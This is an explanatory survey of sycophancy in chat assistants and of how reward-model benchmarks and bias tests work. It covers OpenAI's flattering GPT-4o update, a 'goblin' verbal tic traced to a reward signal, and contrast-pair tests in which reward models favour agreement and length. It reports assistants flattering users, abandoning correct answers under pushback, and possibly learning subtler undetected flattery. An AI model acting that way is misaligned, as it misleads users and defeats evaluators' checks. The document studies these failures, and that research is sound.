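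Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. Users who give a thumbs up or down are always judging replies to their own prompts, so the episode fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that independent raters would yield less sycophantic reward models. It is not a test of that conjecture, because OpenAI changed several other things at the same time.

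The system prompt, as well as training, may have contributed to the flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. OpenAI's fuller account mentions the system prompt only as part of the remedy, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the prompt and how much from training.

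### Why the launch checks missed it

| Check before launch | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed datasets | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| Expert testing | Open-ended conversations between staff and the model | No explicit warning about sycophancy, but some testers disliked the change in tone or felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
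| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Nothing about sycophancy, which no launch test tracked |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |

The A/B test was not fully independent of the new reward, because both used users' thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn approval should get better ratings in such a test, whether or not its advice has improved. In its first statement, the company also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and a brief test can't measure how people feel about flattery after a month.

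OpenAI had to weigh positive measurements against a few testers' sense that something was off. It launched because users had responded well, and has since called that decision wrong. Its researchers were already studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

The company promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

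Under these rules, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. Whether the rules are good depends partly on how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. OpenAI gives no figures on this, and one case in which the doubts were justified can't show how reliable they are.

A company that explains its own failure chooses which details to publish. Lambert reports that some respected people in the field think OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the backlash. He disagrees and attributes the episode to errors in training and evaluation. OpenAI's embarrassing admission that it overruled its own testers makes its account more credible, but outsiders can't check its explanation of the causes.

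### How a reward for playfulness spread goblins

The second case is much less serious, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) provides more evidence about its cause. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in its replies asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became even more common.

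Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which made the word about 78 times as common per response with this personality as without it. A fashion picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly across personalities. But the request for playful language might have been enough to increase the use of the word without training, so OpenAI had to examine the rewards.

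OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. Comparing outputs across tasks could mislead. Suppose every reply about a fantasy game scores 5 and every reply about tax scores 3. Most goblins will appear in the replies about the game, so replies with goblins will have a higher average score even though the reward ignores goblins. Within each task the difference is zero, which correctly shows that goblins don't affect the reward. The covariance rule also depends on comparing outputs within the same task.

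The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out in OpenAI's audit. It scored outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the difference, so the result is better evidence that the signal favoured creature words than of how strongly it favoured them.

The comparison also can't show whether the reward was for the word "goblin" or for the playful sentence around it. Goblins would become more common either way, but the remedy would differ. If the reward was for whimsy in general, a developer who removed only the goblins might soon see other creatures mentioned too often. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

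OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature words also became more common without it. During training, the rates with and without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. If both had tripled, for example, a rate of 3% would have become 9% and a rate of 0.04% would have become 0.12%. The covariance rule leaves out this kind of spillover between prompts.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers reuse outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A model that learns from such examples starts out using the words more often, so by the first-order rule, the same reward then has a larger effect.

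OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality but still used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit clearly no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI had to add an instruction against the words in Codex. It has not published a training run that removed only the reused examples or only the reward, so it is unknown how much of the habit came from the examples and how much directly from the reward.

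### People and assistants in conversation logs

Company reports contain little information about how often assistants ask questions. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied this using three collections of English conversations. WildChat contains conversations with several OpenAI models, from users who agreed to share them in exchange for free access. Bing Chat, a Microsoft service with millions of users, also ran on OpenAI models. MultiWOZ provides a human comparison because a person plays the assistant.

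GPT-4o-mini labelled what each turn did. Its labels matched those of the researchers reasonably well on 30 conversations (an average F1 of 0.75).

| | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turns that ask for or give clarification | 2% | 2% |
| User's turns that ask for or give clarification | 6% | 3% |
| User's follow-ups for each follow-up by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |
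| Assistant's turns that go beyond what the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User's turns that correct or restate something | 23% | 7% |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that models are three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification, but the humans in this comparison are the assistants' own users. People who played the assistant clarified as rarely as the models did, in 2% of turns, so these logs are not evidence that models clarify less than a person would in the same role.

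The gap in follow-ups is more convincing, because users and human assistants followed up at similar rates. But a request such as "Can you make it longer?" counts as a follow-up, and people who want something from an assistant make more of these requests than the assistant does. The researchers caution that differences between the collections make direct comparisons difficult.

Models differ most clearly from human assistants in how much they provide beyond what the user requested. The models went beyond the request in 45% of their turns. An assistant that doesn't know which of three things a user wants can ask, or it can supply all three. Supplying all three may sometimes save the user a turn, but it also gives them more to read.

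After a user had addressed one misunderstanding, their next turn was more likely to address another. In WildChat, the chance that a user's first turn addressed a misunderstanding was 12%, but after one such turn the chance for the next was 30%. In Bing Chat the figures were 8% and 32%. Successful turns also tended to follow one another. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as compounding and suggest that models should intervene early.

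These rates could arise without one failure causing another. Suppose one conversation in ten is about something the model handles badly and has a 56% chance of a correction at every turn, while all other conversations have a 7% chance. The overall rate is then 12%, and the rate after a correction is 30%, even though turns within a conversation don't influence each other. In that case, an early clarifying question would help only if it made the task easier for the model. Researchers could test whether it helps by having an assistant ask one early in a random half of conversations.

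Some failures are visible only across conversations. WildChat users with several sessions began 10.7% of those sessions by repeating or correcting a request from the previous half hour, apparently because they had given up and started again.

The researchers also built a benchmark, RIFTS, from the logs. They trained a model to predict, from a user's message alone, whether the user would next build on the reply, seek clarification or correct a misunderstanding. Its predictions were only modestly better than chance (0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They kept the messages on which it had been correct and confident, which gave 1,740 tasks. A model being tested has to ask a suitable question where the user was likely to need more turns, and otherwise just answer.

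Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 answered directly in 96% of the cases where this was right, but took the right initiative in only 2% of the others. Some of those other cases plainly call for a question, such as a piece of code with no instructions, but some are debatable. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" has a useful direct answer, and the user can add details afterwards. The models hardly ever opened with a question, but they should have done so less often than the 2% result implies.

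### Questions and closing offers in 2026

More recent measurements suggest that how much a model asks depends on the version and the task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. GPT-5.4 sought much less context from the user, and its replies were 24% longer. It was more precise when the conversation already contained enough information and better at seeking context before referring people to care, but worse at seeking context when something might be missing. The overall score barely changed (62.6% against 63.3%), so a developer who looked only at the total would have missed these differences.

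Models that carry out long tasks on a computer also vary in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a test of such agents, reports that GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of 100 sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. GPT-5.2's questions tended to be specific, such as which quarter's data to use, while Claude's were broader.

The type of question matters too, so counting questions alone can make a model look like a better interviewer than it is. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) describes models interviewing simulated clients about the software the clients wanted. The models asked many exploratory questions but few clarifying ones, and the clarifying questions were less effective.

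Such a count would also include closing offers, which seldom ask for information the model needs. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' online posts about ChatGPT, describes replies that end with "Would you like me to...". Some users took these endings as an attempt to keep them talking. Complaints show that the habit exists and annoys people, but not how common it is.

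*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) comes closest to counting the replies that end with a routine offer. It looked for proposals by the assistant about how it would proceed, in 9,410 assistant turns from a later WildChat release. One language model found candidates and another verified 395 of them, equivalent to 4.2% of turns. The share of replies that end with a routine offer could be higher or lower, because the count leaves out any proposals the first model missed and a proposal need not come at the end of a reply. The study also recorded whether users accepted, revised or ignored each proposal, which is a sensible way to tell useful offers from routine ones.

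*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in assistants, has a judge flag anything that prolongs a conversation beyond what the user asked for. Its examples include cliffhangers, invitations to return and endings such as "Try it and let me know!" The judge might also flag an offer to convert a recipe to metric units, depending on whether the user seemed to want the conversion.

### How companies measure sycophancy now

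OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the new model's safety tests, came out three months after the GPT-4o episode. It describes training that used a sycophancy score as a reward. On a fixed set of conversations chosen to provoke bad responses, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before it answers scored 0.040 (lower is better).

The card also reports early A/B tests on real traffic, in which sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI calls these results preliminary and gives no absolute rates, so the fall could be from 10% of responses to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%. Still, measuring sycophancy in live traffic is a considerable improvement on April, when the A/B test measured only whether people liked the model.

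Training against a score can make the score less informative. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the card, argues that a model penalised for noticeable flattery may learn to flatter in ways people don't notice. Its author concedes that subtler flattery would be a large improvement in the short term. OpenAI does not say whether the grader used in training also produced the published results. If it did, a separate grader or human readers would be a better check.

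The choice of conversations is another difficulty, because many of OpenAI's tests use hard cases on which earlier models had failed. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that error rates from its safety tests of this kind do not represent average traffic. To come closer to a forecast for GPT-5.4, OpenAI took anonymised conversations that people had had with GPT-5.2, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated rates of disallowed content and of deceptive behaviour, including needless requests for confirmation, and repeated the estimate of disallowed content for GPT-5.5.

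The same procedure could estimate a new model's rate of sycophancy before release. It would miss habits that build up over a conversation, because every earlier reply comes from the old model. Tests with simulated users can catch some of these habits, and OpenAI now uses them to check for emotional reliance over long conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* had already added a test set for emotional reliance, one of the subjects missing from the April launch checks.

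Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier judged that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but the rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

Claude was also sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the rest. Anthropic thinks pressure from users and hearing only one side of a story make it harder for the model to stay neutral. This agrees with the experiments in which assistants abandoned correct answers when challenged. But the logs alone can't establish that pushback causes sycophancy, because people may push back most on subjects where Claude is more sycophantic anyway.

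Anthropic used the patterns it found to write artificial conversations about relationships and trained its next models on them. In a stress test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The test used real conversations in which earlier models had already been sycophantic, and the new model had to continue them as if the earlier replies were its own, which makes it hard to change course. Choosing conversations in which earlier models had failed may make those models look worse than they would on a fresh sample. Anthropic also says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, since many other things changed between the models.

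A low sycophancy score may also have drawbacks. When Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, it added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that after the release of GPT-5, which had much lower sycophancy scores, many people complained that it lacked the personality of GPT-4o, to which they had become attached. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, and in October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o for those who wanted that.

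## Accuracy benchmarks for reward models and what they predict

OpenAI learned of the flattery and the goblins from models that people were already using. A developer can look for such problems earlier by testing the reward model, which does not require training a dialogue model. The usual test gives each prompt two replies, one clearly better than the other. The reward model scores both, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better reply higher.

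Developers can test a reward model on votes held back from training, but raters disagree so often that accuracy on the older public sets of votes peaks at 60% to 70%, according to *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). The paper therefore introduces a benchmark made of pairs of replies with a checkable reason for preferring one.

### Two generations of RewardBench

The first RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of replies, one better and one worse, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. A coding pair contains a working program and one with a bug. A safety pair may contain a refusal and a harmful answer, or a helpful answer and a needless refusal. In many of the harder chat pairs, the worse reply looks good but answers a slightly different prompt. Random guessing scores 50%. The best open reward model tested by Lambert and colleagues scored 89.0 overall, a total that also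 gave some weight to older preference datasets.

RewardBench scores soon clustered near the top of the scale. *Think Twice* (2025) lists several reward models from 2024 at 92 to 94. One of these, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 93.8 on RewardBench but only 67.3 and 60.2 on two other benchmarks. A smaller model, InternLM2-7B-Reward, scored 87.6 on RewardBench but had the same average across all three. Much of the larger model's lead was therefore specific to RewardBench.

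*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unreleased messages from real users, so reward models are less likely to have been trained on them. Most items have one correct reply and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the correct one highest, so guessing gets 25%. The last column gives the scores of the leading model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

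| Domain | Items | What makes a reply correct | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language-model judges both find it accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys a rule that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | It has the right answer, checked by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as the rubric for the request demands | 96.7 |
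| Focus | 495 | It answers the prompt itself and not an altered version | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several right answers, such as any colour of the rainbow | 81.2 |

The leader, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, averages 84.1 over the six domains, ahead of much larger general models acting as judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5). *One Bias After Another* still named the same reward model as the leader in 2026. Researchers don't always report the full benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain and sets aside 500 of the other items for developing its judges' instructions, so its scores are not comparable with those on the leaderboard.

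Scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable either. On an item with four replies, a reward model fails if any wrong reply scores higher than the correct one. Each item therefore contains three pairs, each matching the correct reply with a wrong one. The leading model fails 15.4% of the factuality items, getting one to three pairs wrong on each, so it ranks between 85% and 95% of the pairs correctly.

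### Choosing replies and training on them

A benchmark is useful to a developer if reward models that score higher on it lead to better dialogue models. Researchers have tested this for best-of-N, where the reward model only picks among finished replies, and for training.

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts its best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues used a Tülu 3 model, taken after SFT, to write 16 replies to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and similar skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the replies it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the replies they selected. The reward models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so the correlation is a weaker guide to choosing between two good ones.

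Results after training were much harder to predict. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models for PPO, starting from the same Tülu model. That model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and DPO on the preference data used for their reward models brought it to 60.3. Reward models with very low benchmark scores did worse than the rest, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version. Several of the top scorers hardly helped. Malik and colleagues attribute this to these reward models having started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy came from Tülu 3, a separate branch of the same family. Results also suffered when the prompts used to train the reward model differed from those used in PPO.

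They reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run. That is a sensible way to find out what a reward model can achieve, but it hides any decline from over-optimisation later in the run.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a smaller difference between the two uses in an artificial setting. They trained ten reward models from one Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training votes for each. Every reward model took a turn as the "golden" one, whose scores counted as the truth, with the other nine as imperfect proxies. For each of the 90 pairings, the researchers calculated how much of the possible gain the proxy delivered:

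share of gain = ( golden reward after optimising the proxy − golden reward at the start ) / ( golden reward after optimising the golden model − golden reward at the start )

A proxy's accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, but proxies of similar accuracy often produced quite different shares. Measuring accuracy on the same kind of task helped only for best-of-N. Accuracy on mathematics pairs correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics prompts, but at only 0.15 with PPO results, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects the others.

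The most informative pairs of replies also differed between best-of-N and PPO. A proxy's ability to tell middling replies from poor ones mattered most for best-of-N, while its ability to tell excellent replies from middling ones mattered more for PPO, which pushed the policy further. A benchmark made of correct and plainly wrong replies therefore suits best-of-N better than PPO.

Reversing votes at random makes a reward model less reliable without biasing it towards any particular kind of response. Real reward models also differ in their biases, so accuracy may predict less about them than it did in this experiment.

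### A test with real users

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used reward models to train dialogue models, then had the public compare them. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked the replies. For each prompt, the top-ranked reply was paired as the preferred one with a reply from a randomly chosen rank as the rejected one. DPO on each set of pairs produced nine dialogue models that differed only in the reward model used. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on these models and a few without this DPO training.

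For five of the nine, *Think Twice* also lists the RewardBench score.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Users' rating of the trained dialogue model |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6 | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 1172 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 1173 |
| None (the starting model) | | 1178 |

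Of the five reward models, only the one with the lowest RewardBench score clearly improved the dialogue model. The other four left its rating about where it started, given that each rating is uncertain by roughly ten points either way. Across all nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with users' ratings. The differences in rating were modest, however. The best of the nine reward models led to a rating of 1216, which is 44 points above the worst, and on the usual Elo scale a 44-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons.

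Frick and colleagues also built their own benchmark and report a correlation of 0.77 between it and the ratings. The best single predictor was accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena. With nine reward models, an observed correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, and choosing the best of many measures after seeing the results inflates the correlation. The negative result for RewardBench is also uncertain with so few reward models, and it applies only among reward models that had already scored well.

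A reward model's lowest score across prompt categories predicted the ratings slightly better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that training exploits whichever weakness a reward model has. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) takes this as a reason to design leaderboards to find shortcomings instead of averaging scores.

### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

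Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with perfect accuracy can still train a policy extremely slowly.

Suppose a policy gives three replies to a prompt equally often and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score the replies between 0 and 1. (The numbers are invented.)

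| Reply | True quality | Accurate reward model | Rough reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Poor | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The accurate model ranks all six pairs correctly, while the rough one puts the poor reply above the middling one. But reinforcement learning reinforces a reply according to how far its reward exceeds the policy's current average reward. The best reply exceeds that average by only 0.01 under the accurate model, where the average is 0.99, and by 0.5 under the rough model, where the average is 0.5. For a simple policy with one adjustable number per reply, true quality at first rises 35 times as fast with the rough model.

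More training doesn't fully solve this if there is a KL penalty. At β = 1, the ideal policy for the accurate model still gives the best reply only 34% of the time, compared with 51% for the rough model. Multiplying the accurate model's rewards by 50 would close the gap, but putting both models on a common scale would not, because the accurate model's rewards already span the whole range from 0 to 1. Nearly all of that range separates sensible replies from gibberish, which this policy never writes.

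Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the reward variance, the average squared distance between the rewards of the policy's own replies and their mean. It is 0.00007 for the accurate model and 0.13 for the rough one. They prove that the time needed for a given gain in reward has a minimum that grows as

reward variance^(−1/3)

so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer. Best-of-N has no such problem. It uses only the order of the scores, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. The DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues also used only the order, so it could not have shown an effect of reward variance.

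The researchers tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model's scores as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own replies and replies by other models. They also made a compressed version of the ground truth, which ranked replies in the same order but with smaller gaps between scores. The table shows two of the five trained models, along with the ground truth and its compressed version, which both rank replies perfectly. All four are on the same scale.

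| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on other models' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on other models' replies | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| The truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| The truth, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on a compressed version of the true reward raised true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward itself. With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

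After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies. The negative correlation is due in large part to the study's design, since two of only seven reward models were perfectly accurate and had low variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

Razin and colleagues then paired four public reward models with several policies and found that the best reward model depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B, one of the four, had the highest variance for every policy. The reward it assigned rose the most during training, but true reward did not rise with it because the model was inaccurate. Dependence on the policy could also help explain why lineage mattered in the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, though they did not test this.

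The usual form of GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which partly avoids slow training by enlarging small differences between rewards. It also enlarges any noise in those differences.

### Errors that help and errors that don't matter

The rough reward model's mistake was to score the middling reply too low. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that such a mistake can speed up training. If a policy gives a middling reply more often than the best one, rewarding the middling reply correctly can raise its probability so much that progress stalls for an arbitrarily long time. Scoring it too low keeps the policy from concentrating on it, so the policy can move to the best reply sooner.

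Other errors, such as a wrong reward for a reply that the policy almost never gives, make little difference. The proof covers only replies whose probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. It is therefore compatible with the earlier example, in which a few charming questions came to dominate under strong optimisation pressure.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design accuracy measures that weight harmful errors more heavily. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually correlated better with results after RLHF than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

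### How 95% accuracy can hide a bonus for agreement

So far, a better dialogue model has meant one with higher scores or more votes. A reward model can do well by that standard and still change a conversational habit of the dialogue model trained with it.

Suppose a reward model rates quality perfectly, except that it adds 0.2 to the score of every reply that agrees with the user's opinion. Suppose also that the quality gap between the two replies in each benchmark pair is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that in a quarter of the pairs only the worse reply agrees with the user. The bonus reverses the order of those pairs when the gap is below 0.2, which is true of one in five. The reward model therefore ranks 5% of all pairs wrongly, giving it an accuracy of 95%.

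A developer now trains a policy on this reward model, using prompts where agreement has nothing to do with quality. The policy starts out agreeing in 30% of its replies. By the covariance rule, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2β), so the ideal policy agrees 49% of the time at β = 4 and 76% at β = 10. If the developer instead uses a reward model with the same 95% benchmark score but errors unrelated to agreement, the rate stays at 30%.

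The bonus for agreement has so little effect on accuracy because the replies in most pairs differ in quality by more than the bonus. During training, however, the policy can receive the bonus on every reply, including when the possible replies are otherwise equally good. This reward model would score 100% on a benchmark whose pairs never differ in agreement.

RewardBench 2 comes closest to testing for such a bonus in its Ties domain, where part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This penalises a reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green". But if right answers score at least 1 higher than wrong ones, a spread of 0.2 among the right answers passes easily, and at β = 10 it would multiply the odds of the favoured colour over the other by more than seven. None of the six domains varies agreement, length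 or hedging while keeping everything else fixed, and *One Bias After Another* found biases involving all three in the current leader.

### What a good score justifies

A very low score is a good reason to reject a reward model. A high score is a good reason to use it for best-of-N on similar tasks, but a weaker reason to use it for training. Malik and colleagues call accuracy necessary but not sufficient for RLHF, and advise developers to apply the leading model's recipe to a model from the policy's own lineage instead of using the leading model itself. Before a full training run, developers can also sample replies from the policy, check how much the reward model's scores for them vary, and have people judge some pairs of replies.

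Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs may also overstate how dependable a reward model is. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that small changes of wording can reverse a correct preference. The researchers kept rewriting the words the reward was most sensitive to until the order flipped, so the result shows that such rewordings exist but not how often they occur by chance. Some of their other changes are debatable. For example, they added a warning to the correct reply that it may be misleading, and a reader might reasonably mark the reply down for that.

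A good score also doesn't justify claiming that training will leave conversational habits unchanged, even when the benchmark uses human votes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that when human approval is the signal for both training and evaluation, the two tend to fail together. Frick and colleagues, for example, used votes from Chatbot Arena both to test the reward models and to rate the dialogue models. If those voters like agreement, a reward model that gives agreement a bonus will look better on both counts, and removing that bonus may lower its benchmark score.

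## Tests for unwanted preferences in a reward model

A bonus for agreement can hide behind a high benchmark score because the two replies in a pair usually differ in many ways at once. Testers can isolate it with a contrast pair, two replies that differ, as far as possible, in one feature only. Suppose a reward model gives "The answer is 12" a score of 1.5 and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12" a score of 0.3. Both replies give the same answer, so the hedge costs 1.2. (These scores are invented.)

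*One Bias After Another* used contrast pairs to test five reward models. Three are from Skywork's V2 series, including the leader on RewardBench 2. One is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the other is a 2023 model based on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model.

### Length, hedging and agreement

| Reward model | Picks the correct answer when it is short | Picks the correct answer when it is long | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer hedges (points) | Gives way to a wrong suggestion |
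|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B (the leader) | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% |

For the length test, a Llama model attempted each school mathematics problem in a set 100 times. The researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each, then had the model write a longer version of the correct one. The short solutions averaged about 180 words and the long ones 477. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct solution was short but picked it 84% of the time when it was long, so it was mostly responding to length. The four newer models picked the correct solution less often when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long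 replies, and the researchers think this overcorrected.

A reader might reasonably prefer the shorter of two correct solutions, so a deduction for padding is an error only when it puts a wrong solution above a correct one. Some of the rewrites may also contain new mistakes, because a fairly small model wrote them.

The scores of all five reward models, however, rise with length on the ordinary replies in RewardBench 2, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. This is compatible with the models penalising padding, since longer unpadded replies often contain more information. A contrast pair measures the effect of one feature alone, but everything that accompanies the feature in the policy's own replies also affects training. Developers therefore need contrast pairs to find what to fix and samples from the policy to predict the effects of training.

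To test hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average when only the correct answer was hedged. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the leading model scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one in only 26.5% of pairs. When both answers were wrong, the reward models usually scored the plain one higher too, although AllenAI's model scored the hedged one higher in 63% of pairs on one of the four question sets. The test used a single phrase in front of very short answers, so it is weaker evidence of how reward models treat a hedge that carries information, such as a warning that roasting time depends on the oven.

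The order of a question's options also mattered. When the options appeared in a sentence, the leading model's accuracy on mathematics questions differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On another question set, the order did not affect its accuracy.

To test for agreement with the user, the researchers added a line in which the user suggests an answer. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so that errors could not be put down to a lack of knowledge. When the suggestion was wrong, the models switched to it in 24% to 63% of cases. Even when the user suggested the right answer, the leading model kept to it 89% of the time, and DeBERTa only 60%. Part of what looks like agreement may therefore be a reaction to any extra sentence in the prompt. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* shows how sensitive these scores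 can be to wording, so it is worth repeating each contrast pair in several phrasings.

### A preference for the style of particular models

Reward models might also favour text that sounds like a particular language model. For each of ten language models, *One Bias After Another* measured how probable a reply was under that model compared with the median of the other nine, then correlated this relative probability with the reward over 4,800 replies. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was only 0.08 to 0.12. But the correlation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was positive with all five reward models and reached 0.37 with one.

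This test provides weaker evidence than the others because the replies differ in content as well as style. Replies typical of Qwen2.5 may simply be better than replies typical of Llama 2, which tended to get lower rewards from the three Skywork models. A stricter test would be to rewrite the same content in each model's style and compare the scores.

### Removing a direction

A reward model turns a prompt and reply into a list of numbers, h, and its last layer turns h into a score. To remove a bias, the researchers used much the same method that Anand and colleagues used on the AI-like style of dialogue models. For hedging, they subtracted the average h of answers without the hedge from that of the same answers with it, and scaled the result to length one. They then removed this direction, p, from every reply before the last layer computed its score:

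new h = h − α × ( p · h ) × p

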